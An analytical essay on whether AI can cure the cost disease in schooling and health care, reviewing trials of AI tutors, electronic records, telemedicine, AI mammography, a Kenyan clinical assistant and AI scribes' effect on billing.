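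The other objection is stronger. Helland and Tabarrok reason that a constant cause can't explain a rising price, but Caplan uses rent control to show how it can. Suppose a city caps rents at $500 a month in 1960, when every flat costs less than that. The cap has no effect until market rents rise past $500, when it creates a shortage even though the rule hasn't changed. Caplan thinks licensing rules work the same way, such as those that require primary teachers to have degrees or limit what nurses can sell directly to patients.

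A rule that every class must have a licensed teacher matters more for AI than for the history of prices. The rule adds little to schools' costs while no software can do a teacher's job, because schools would hire the teacher anyway. If AI becomes able to do most of the job, the same rule will prevent most of the saving. Danco expects governments to protect jobs by adding similar rules that require a human to perform or approve certain tasks.

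Savings in medicine would also be limited because doctors' pay is only about 20% of American health spending, according to Slate Star Codex. By the formula above, an AI that did half of doctors' work for free would save at most 10% of that spending.

### Would AI end the cost disease?

Baumol's account depends on people continuing to do some kinds of work while machines improve at others. In the optimistic case, AI takes over teaching and medical advice. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, find that switching a task from a person to a machine produces no productivity growth in itself. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors they examined. After 35 years at that rate, the cost of using a machine for a task, relative to using a person, falls to a little over a third of its starting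 level. AI models have recently improved far faster than that.

Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, objects to using Baumol to play down AI. AI could transform large sectors and greatly raise living standards even if the whole economy keeps growing slowly because workers move into jobs that AI can't do. Someone who wants cheaper schooling needs to know how far AI raises productivity in schools, which can't be inferred from the cost disease.

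Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, gives the opposing case in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Things that technology makes very cheap usually shrink as a share of the economy. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Generating electricity is now only about 2% of Britain's economy, and printing 0.5%. Coyle expects the same to happen to the thinking that AI makes abundant, while other activities take up a larger share of spending. She argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, but that economists studying AI rarely ask what the extra productivity will be for.

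An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a year of schooling costs $100, of which $60 pays for tasks that AI can do and $40 pays for tasks that need a person. Suppose also that wages double over the following 35 years, as in the earlier example of the factory and the school.

| | Tasks AI can do | Tasks that need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without AI | $60 | $40 | $100 |
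| Today, with AI at a tenth of the cost | $6 | $40 | $46 |
| In 35 years, with AI almost free | about $0 | $80 | about $80 |
| In 35 years, without AI | $120 | $80 | $200 |

AI immediately cuts the bill by more than half, and in 35 years schooling costs 60% less than it would have without AI. But after the first drop the price starts rising again, because nearly all of it is now the wages of people doing the remaining tasks. To stop the rise, AI would have to keep taking over those tasks too. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the remaining tasks cost, which is $40 in this example, and whether that amount shrinks.

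Danco quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculates that at the end of this process a specially trained person who does the last 1% of a job can demand very high pay, but that the pay collapses once a machine can do that part too. If so, a school's staff costs might stay high for years and then fall suddenly, so a long period without savings would not prove that savings will never come.

Part of the $40 may remain even if AI can do everything, because people value dealing with a person. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects more spending to go to services that people value partly because a human provides them. Coyle also expects value to shift towards human relationships and trust. Even Altman said in the 2025 interview that people might prefer a human doctor to a better AI one, and that society could take much longer to become comfortable with AI than the technology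 takes to arrive.

Employment in health and social care has so far kept growing. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* found that since the end of 2023 it had grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. Ageing populations explain much of that, and AI was still barely used in many of these jobs.

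## What have trials of AI tutors found?

The forecasts for 2035 and 2040 assume that AI tutors teach well, which researchers can already check. Schools adopted the tutors before the results were in. The number of American pupils using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 in the 2023–24 school year to 700,000 in 2024–25, according to K-12 Dive. The March 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a research review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, found no high-quality study of how AI tools affected pupils in American schools. The November edition, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found five, out of 42 worldwide on AI tools for students.

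### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports what is probably the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. It ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises. Pupils in those grades could open the AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click, and it gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included some practice software without conversational AI.

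Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, although the timetable allowed more than two hours. Schools often shortened or cancelled sessions, and the average includes pupils who had caught up and left. Pupils still attending in the second year averaged 45 minutes.

The program raised scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.08 SD in the second. The average over both years was 0.06 SD, enough to lift a median pupil to between the 52nd and 53rd percentile. For pupils who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14 SD. These results are modest and slightly fragile, since the two-year average is significant only at the 10% level and the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. Khan Academy also used scores from the same test to choose each pupil's exercises, so the gains may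 be smaller on the state examination, for which the researchers were still awaiting results.

The trial compared a whole package with ordinary sessions, so it can't isolate the effect of the AI. But another study, which Oreopoulos co-wrote, had estimated the effect of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo. Each hour of practice in a year added 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Pupils in the trial practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, so the exercises alone should have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The actual gain was 0.08 SD, which leaves little to attribute to the AI. Khanmigo may have helped somewhat, because weaker pupils usually gain less per hour than these estimates, but the adult in the room may also have helped.

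The logs offer a simple explanation. In the second year 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil used it on only a third of the days they practised. When pupils made a mistake during an exercise, which is when a tutor should be most useful, the median pupil sent a message 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by type:

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
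|---|---|
| Numbers or short answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Jokes, essay requests and other unrelated messages | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a pupil who types "48" may be barely trying or doing exactly what Khanmigo asked. Still, only about one message in seven contained a question about the mathematics or an explanation of it.

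In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo more prominent by setting it to open by itself soon after an exercise loaded, but the share of exercises in which pupils sent a message did not detectably change. The fuller redesign that Khan has described reached schools only after the trial had ended. According to Chalkbeat, Khan said the results showed how much motivation matters.

The licence cost about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil, so the software was far cheaper per unit of gain. That comparison leaves out the cost of the adults who led the sessions, because the schools were already paying them. With the $100,000 salary and six-hour teaching day assumed earlier, an adult's half-hour a day with six pupils costs about $1,400 per pupil per year, more than 90 times the licence, and the trial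 did not reduce that cost. Oreopoulos and Low warn against reading their results as a case for replacing tutors or teachers.

### Adding AI to the same software

A second experiment in the same county tested the AI more directly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 middle-school pupils use a practice program called NUMI for one class period. All the pupils got the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and the program randomly gave some of them an AI tutor as well when they logged in. It also required some pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

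Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. In a short test about a week later, the AI made a visible difference only for pupils who had to get three in a row right. Among these pupils, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question matching their first exercise, though this result was only marginally significant. The rule gave pupils a reason to want help, since copying one answer would not get them past the next question. But the rule alone produced no clear gain on the later test.

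This is some of the best evidence that conversation with an AI can add something to practice software. The effect is small, but the treatment lasted only one lesson.

AI can also help by choosing what students practise. *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Needleman, 2026) describes a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools in which every student had the same AI tutor. A randomly chosen half worked through problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty based on their results and their conversations with the tutor. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the personalised order raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. Suppes's drills adjusted difficulty from day to day in the 1960s, but based only on whether answers were right or wrong.

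### The University of Maryland's AI assistant

The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland. Before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it. In autumn 2025, Liu's team randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, while the others taught the same or similar courses without it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used course materials the instructors selected.

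*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2,379 undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the AI assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, co-wrote the paper. Carnoy and Levin had suspected that evaluators close to a project judged it too kindly, but that bias can't explain a result this bad.

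The estimate is much less certain than a sample of 2,379 students would suggest, because the researchers randomised instructors rather than individual students, and there were only 30 instructors. If instructors' average grades varied by 0.4 SD because some marked more generously than others, then with 15 pairs of instructors, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.29 SD in either direction about one time in 20. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates a loss of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is significant only at the 10% level. The larger figure of 0.37 SD comes from a subset of the courses, so it depends on even fewer instructors. Participation also depends partly on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets.

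The result is also hard to explain because few students used the assistant. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of students with access tried it even once. About 40% of those had a single session, and most of the use was in one or two science and engineering courses. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD would mean that each user lost about 1.9 SD, enough to move a median student to roughly the 3rd percentile. That is far too large an effect to be believable for a tool that many of them opened only once.

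Bartanen expected so little use to have an effect near zero, and thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone. He also doubts that the trial tested tutoring. The assistant answered directly by default. It also had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. Liu and colleagues found that students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 74% of requests, practised or prepared for tests in 11%, and asked for feedback on their own work in 0.7%.

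The assistant could have harmed even students who never opened it. An official AI tool might, for example, have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework, or led instructors to do less. Liu and colleagues caution that students had many other AI tools around them. But students in the comparison courses could use ChatGPT too, so the official tool would have had to change habits a great deal to cause the loss. Chance differences between instructors seem a likelier explanation for most of it. The trial gives universities no reason to expect such a tool to raise grades, but it is weak evidence that the tool lowers them.

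### Getting pupils to use a tutor

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a more encouraging study that Liu released at the same time. A mathematics program called Goblins was available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils through text, speech and drawings on a shared whiteboard. The tutor appeared as a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher and could also speak Spanish.

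Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher in a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. However, pupils were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so the comparison has the same weakness as the studies behind the five-percent problem. The organisation that commissioned the research hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

The usage figures don't depend on that comparison. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, which is good for educational software but still not much work. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, the sort of target that makers of older programs set. Goblins may have done better by requiring less work, as ASSISTments did with small amounts set by teachers. Liu gives some of the credit to the voice and the cartoon teacher.

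Scheduling time for an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that pupils will use it either. In a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program, pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) assigned people to encourage pupils who were using an AI reading tutor. The pupils used it more, but their reading scores did not rise. This suggests that low use is not the whole problem, although the extra use may have been too little to affect test scores.

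### When the AI does the work

Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 anything, and a third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld answers. Both AI groups did better than the first group during practice. But Bailey reports that on a test without AI, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the group that had no AI. Many had probably relied on it too much, asking for answers and copying them.

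Students with the hint-giving version avoided this harm but did no better on the test than those without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

The same thing seems to happen outside experiments. Walker and colleagues describe a study of a mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT appeared, students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into it than on problems with graphs, which were harder to copy. They then did relatively worse in supervised tests on the problems they could paste. Current chatbots can read a graph from a screenshot, so including graphs no longer does much to stop students from handing problems to a chatbot.

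Unrestricted access to AI does not always reduce learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and some could use it from the start. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it from the start did better than those who had to wait. The students may not have misused the tutor because they had a reason to learn the material rather than just finish an exercise.

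In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Walker and colleagues report that those with AI did better in later tests without it. But students who mainly had the AI draft their essay produced better essays only while they had it. Students chose how to use the AI, so this last finding could reflect differences between them.

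An AI tutor therefore needs to be good at refusing tasks it could easily do, a skill chatbot makers don't usually aim for. A school can choose a tutor that refuses, but its pupils will still have an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

### The trials with the largest gains

In most of the favourable trials, students had set sessions for using the tutor, and the comparison group often got less teaching or none.

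In 2024 World Bank researchers tested an after-school English programme in Nigeria. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with teachers' guidance. They scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD higher in English alone. As with Mindspark in Delhi, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the gain may not be due to the software alone. The programme also added to the schools' spending.

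Oreopoulos and Low cite a similar result from Ghana, where Henkel and colleagues tested a WhatsApp mathematics tutor called Rori. In 11 schools, two sessions a week raised pupils' growth in mathematics by about 0.36 standard deviations.

At Harvard, the physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor against a much tougher comparison, a good class in which students worked on problems together while instructors gave feedback (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Each of 194 students had one lesson in class and another with the tutor, in random order. A test straight afterwards showed that they had learned about twice as much from the tutor. According to KQED, the tutor ran on GPT-4, and Kestin had instructed it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try each problem first.

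This is the strongest evidence that an AI tutor can replace a lesson, since the software did what an instructor would otherwise have done. But the trial covered two lessons at a very selective university and didn't test what students remembered later. The team also built the tutor specially for the course, which adds a fixed cost. Nobody has shown that students would keep learning this way for a whole term.

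### AI that helps human tutors

AI can also work through a human tutor, and two trials of this kind, both described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, found gains. In the first, researchers from Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, worked with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor. In some chats a person wrote the messages, and in others Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils did at least as well with the AI's messages as with those from a human tutor alone.

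The comparison with a human tutor is more demanding than the ones in Nigeria or Tennessee. The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with little or no editing, which suggests that one tutor might handle more chats at once. That would save paid time, but a tutor who has to read every message still limits how many pupils the system can serve. The platform also started each chat for the pupils, who believed they were talking to a person. Pupils who know they are talking to software may try less hard.

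In the second trial, only the tutors used the AI. The tool, Tutor CoPilot, suggests what an online tutor might say next, such as a question that leads the pupil towards the answer. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that the trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils at nine American schools. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating beforehand. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year.

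No tutor lost any hours. But a tutoring company could use such a tool to get good results from less experienced tutors, who usually cost less. That would lower the cost of each hour of tutoring without changing the number of hours.

The benefit to weaker staff may not carry over to classrooms. Walker and colleagues report a study in which a general support chatbot for teachers lowered the achievement of lower-performing teachers' pupils. Weaker teachers may find it harder to judge a chatbot's advice, whereas Tutor CoPilot offers a few suggestions about the current problem.

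### How far the results reach

| Tool and place | Compared with | Effect | Paid teaching time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 SD per year | None |
| NUMI, Tennessee | Same software without AI | +3 points on one question, for some pupils | None |
| AI assistant, Maryland | Same courses without it | −0.37 SD in grades, doubtful | None |
| Goblins, Arizona | Pupils who used it less (not randomised) | +0.11 SD | None |
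| Ordinary GPT-4, Turkey | Practice without AI | 17% lower in a later test | None |
| Copilot, Nigeria | No extra lessons | +0.23 SD in English | None, since teachers led extra sessions |
| Physics tutor, Harvard | A well-taught class | About twice the learning | One lesson, before the cost of building the tutor |
| LearnLM, Britain | Human tutors | At least as good | Possibly some |
| Tutor CoPilot, United States | Tutors without it | +4 points in mastery | None |

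Effects were largest in short programmes where students had little choice about using the tutor, and smallest where the tutor was one option among several in an ordinary school year. Reviewers who focus on different trials therefore reach different conclusions. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* draws on four randomised trials and sees "a path to solve the challenge of individualized education at scale". Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* stresses that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that adding human oversight has raised engagement but not achievement. Both could be right if AI tutors work for students who use them properly but most students don't use them that way. Only a long trial that got most students to use a tutor well could confirm this.

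These trials used old models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and both are several generations behind the best models of December 2026. Khanmigo also began on GPT-4 and still relies on OpenAI's technology. Newer models make fewer mistakes, can hold a spoken conversation and can look at a pupil's working, so the learning results probably understate what a tutor built today could do. But a better model can't help pupils who never ask it anything, and it is better at doing their homework for them. The main open question is whether speech and a more active tutor will get pupils to engage, and Goblins is a hint that they might.

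Researchers also know very little about lasting effects. Walker and colleagues found some gains that lasted three days to a week, but no evidence on whether they last longer. Most recent studies took place in universities, and science and computing were the most common subjects. Researchers have little evidence on whether AI tutors narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor pupils. The number of trials is growing quickly. By December 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Impact* listed 172 randomised trials of AI in education, although many did not test tutors.

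AI did not always reduce staff hours, even in trials where it helped staff work faster. Fesler and colleagues reported that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning, with no loss of quality. But teachers who had AI drafts of feedback gave pupils more and better feedback in the same time, so the school got a better service for the same salaries.

None of these trials tested whether a school could manage with fewer teachers. Hamilton County could have tested this fairly easily by putting 12 pupils with each adult in some of the Khanmigo sessions and six in others. If the larger groups had learned as much as the smaller ones, the county could have saved about $700 per pupil, on the same assumptions as before. Some districts would not want to try this. LA School Report found that one had told its teachers that extra help for struggling pupils "has to come from a human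 teacher".

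## Will AI make health services cheaper?

Health care has also had forecasts of savings from technology, and one is specific enough to check. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, a 2005 RAND paper by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, estimated that replacing paper records with electronic ones could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. That was about 4% of what the country spent on health.

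### How RAND arrived at $81 billion

In 2005 at most a quarter of American hospitals, and even fewer doctors' offices, had electronic records. Hillestad and colleagues collected reports of savings from those that did, then used a simulation to estimate the savings if 90% of hospitals and doctors had such systems, which they assumed would take 15 years. They projected that by then greater efficiency would save about $77 billion a year, including $34.7 billion from shorter hospital stays and $13.7 billion from nurses' time. Fewer harmful drug errors would save another $4.5 billion. The systems would cost an average of about $7.6 billion a year, far less than the projected savings.

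The estimate rested on generous assumptions. When a study found that electronic records had saved nothing, the researchers generally blamed poor implementation, so their estimate assumes that implementation goes well. They also assumed that different hospitals' systems could exchange records and that hospitals would reorganise their work. Reducing nurses' paperwork saves money only if the hospital then employs fewer nurses, just as faster homework marking saves money only if a school employs fewer teachers. The researchers acknowledged that hospitals might use the time to improve care instead.

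The paper called the savings "potential" and said they were not predictions. Hillestad was less guarded in public, saying in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) that a national system "could take a significant bite out of health care costs". The article also reports that other papers in the same journal issue questioned the findings. The study's sponsors included Cerner, which sold electronic record systems.

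### Why the savings had not appeared by 2013

Eight years later RAND itself announced, in RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), that the savings had not arrived. Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, went through the assumptions behind the original estimate:

| Assumption in 2005 | Situation in 2013 |
|---|---|
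| Systems can exchange records | Most competing products were not designed to |
| 90% of hospitals and doctors adopt them within 15 years | 27% of hospitals and 40% of doctors had at least a basic system |
| Staff use them effectively | Doctors found them hard to use, and studies did not show the promised gains in safety and productivity |
| Health care changes to take advantage of them | Most providers still earned a fee for each service, and many systems were built mainly for documentation and billing |

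Kellermann and Jones did not blame the original analysis, and still expected the savings to follow once hospitals met its conditions. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a forecast that depends on four conditions, none of which was met in eight years, is a poor basis for a budget and hard to prove wrong. Even the full $81 billion in savings would have offset only about a tenth of the increase in American health spending, which had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

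Nearly all American hospitals have since adopted electronic records, so slow adoption no longer explains much. A later review, the National Academy of Medicine's *Information technology interoperability and use for better care and evidence*, found many studies showing that particular features were useful, but none showing a benefit across the whole industry.

Hillestad and colleagues had themselves identified one of the most persistent obstacles. Hospitals pay for the software, but when patients spend fewer days in hospital, insurers save money and hospitals lose income. A hospital paid for each service therefore has more reason to buy software that helps with billing than software that reduces treatment.

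### Do video visits replace visits to the doctor?

Telemedicine, in which patients consult a doctor by phone or video, promised savings because each visit costs less. But people may also use it for complaints they would otherwise have ignored. The effect on spending depends on how many visits are new:

change in spending per virtual visit = v − s × p

Here v is the price of a virtual visit, p is the price of an ordinary one, and s is the share of virtual visits that replace ordinary ones. If a virtual visit costs $50 and an ordinary one $100, telemedicine saves money only if more than half of the virtual visits replace ordinary ones.

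Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) estimated this share from the 2011–2013 insurance claims of over 300,000 patients. They studied coughs, colds and other acute respiratory illnesses, for which patients could call a telemedicine company directly. Only 12% of the virtual visits replaced a visit to another provider, and the rest were new. Spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year for each person who used the service. At the prices in the example, each virtual visit would add an average of $38 to spending.

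Teladoc, a large telemedicine company, disputed this. Its head, Jason Gorevic, said only 13% of its visits in 2016 were new, according to The Transmitter's *Virtual doctor visits may not reduce healthcare spending*. Teladoc had an interest in reporting a low number. RAND researchers had found that 58% of visits to walk-in clinics in shops were new, so Ashwood's result was not a complete outlier.

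The pandemic provided a much larger test. In 2020 Medicare began paying as much for virtual visits as for ordinary ones. UCLA Health's *Telemedicine has not led to increased use of medical care* describes a study of more than three million insured adults from 2019 to 2023. Greater use of telemedicine was associated with 2.4% fewer visits and 0.5% lower spending, but neither difference was statistically significant. John Mafi, who led the study, said neither hopes for better access nor fears of higher costs had come true. Michigan Medicine's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn’t driven up* likewise reports no rise in total Medicare office visits up to mid-2024.

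A third study, *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, found a small increase in spending. It compared Medicare patients in health systems that averaged 2.5 virtual visits per patient in 2020 with those in systems that averaged 0.7. Spending rose by 1.6% more in the first group, according to Healthcare Dive, but those patients also took their medicines more reliably and went to emergency departments less often.

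These results are compatible with Ashwood's if the supply of doctors matters. The patients in Ashwood's earlier study called companies that had extra doctors waiting. During and after the pandemic, many patients saw their usual doctors by video, and those doctors had no more time than before. A video visit saves the patient a trip but takes about as much of the doctor's time as an office visit, so insurers have little reason to expect large savings.

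### What AI does to the cost of breast screening

AI can save doctors' time directly, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk, and that estimate determined whether one radiologist or two read her mammogram.

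Few uses of AI in medicine have evidence as strong as that for breast screening. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference could easily be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

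A 44% cut in mammogram reading reduces the cost of a screening programme by much less than 44%. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) calculated the costs for 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They used prices from Linköping University Hospital, where a second radiologist reads 30% of mammograms and AI replaces the second reading for the rest.

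| Cost per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the mammograms | €332,801 | €333,062 | +€261 |
| Radiologists' reading time | €61,729 | €41,027 | −€20,703 |
| AI licence | – | €20,840 | +€20,840 |
| Follow-up tests and other screening costs | €134,815 | €134,968 | +€153 |
| Treating breast cancer | €2,998,943 | €2,939,071 | −€59,872 |
| Total | €3,528,288 | €3,468,967 | −€59,320 |

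Reading accounts for only about 12% of the cost of screening, so even a free AI that did all the reading could not save more than that. A radiologist's reading costs about €2.70, so avoiding 70% of second readings saves about €1.90 per examination. In practice the licence cost about the same, which used up the entire saving. Competition between suppliers may lower the licence price, but as long as a supplier can charge roughly what a hospital saves, the hospital's budget won't fall.

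The model's overall saving of 1.7% comes from finding cancers earlier, when they are cheaper to treat. The saving on treatment is probably smaller than the table shows. Lyth and colleagues published before the trial's final results, and their method implied that AI would roughly halve the number of cancers appearing between screenings. The trial found a reduction of 12%, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The benefit to patients may still justify the licence.

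Reading mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that it took up 9% of working time at Norway's breast centres, because each reading lasts a minute or less. Replacing one of the two readers with AI nationwide would save 4.5% of radiologists' time, or about 3.3 of 71 full-time posts.

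More false alarms could easily cancel this out. If the share of women called back for more tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would require 4.6 posts. The Swedish trial avoided this problem, but it kept a radiologist involved in every case. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, a model in which AI read the mammograms alone missed the fewest cancers but produced many more false alarms and raised total costs.

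### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Wealthy countries use AI to support specialists, while many poorer countries have few doctors of any kind. Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial there that enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. The researchers randomly gave about half of 103 officers an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation and offered advice without being asked.

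Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The assistant did improve the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so a trial needs many patients to show that fewer errors improve health.

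The AI cost four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, so the clinics saved 11 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system. But the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the assistant, so Penda needed as many officers as before.

Officers also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases, and the panel judged that 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. These clinics would have gained more from using the advice they already had than from the better advice a newer model would probably give.

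### AI that writes notes and bills

American hospitals have adopted AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Their main purpose is to reduce paperwork. But the notes also determine the bill, because insurers pay more for a complicated visit or a sicker patient. If a scribe records details that a busy doctor would have left out, the hospital can charge more for the same visit.

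In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, doctors who used a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year (cited in Advisory Board, 2026). *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system gained much more, $1,004 per provider per month. Some of this money may come from seeing more patients, which would be a real increase in care. But Caroline Pearson of the Peterson institute told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and hospitals all privately agreed that scribes were increasing "coding intensity", meaning that hospitals bill for more, or more serious, conditions and services.

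The size of the effect is uncertain. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of six large hospitals and health systems that had adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, all of them moved towards the more expensive billing codes for office visits. But the national rules for choosing these codes changed in 2021, which could explain part of the shift.

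The largest estimate comes from an insurers' group, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. It says that a sharp rise in patients recorded as having complex conditions added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, that moved patients into categories that pay hospitals more. The association found no matching change in treatment. Its analysis doesn't separate the effect of AI from other reasons for the rise, and hospitals replied that it lacked context. Blue Cross companies insure roughly a third of Americans, so even the full amount comes to about $3 per insured person per year.

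It could grow, though. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient under employers' insurance to rise by 9% in 2027, the biggest increase in 17 years. PwC names AI coding tools as the fastest-growing cause, but not the largest. Some insurers have responded by cutting payments, according to Axios. If all insurers do this, hospitals and insurers could pay for competing software while patients receive the same care.

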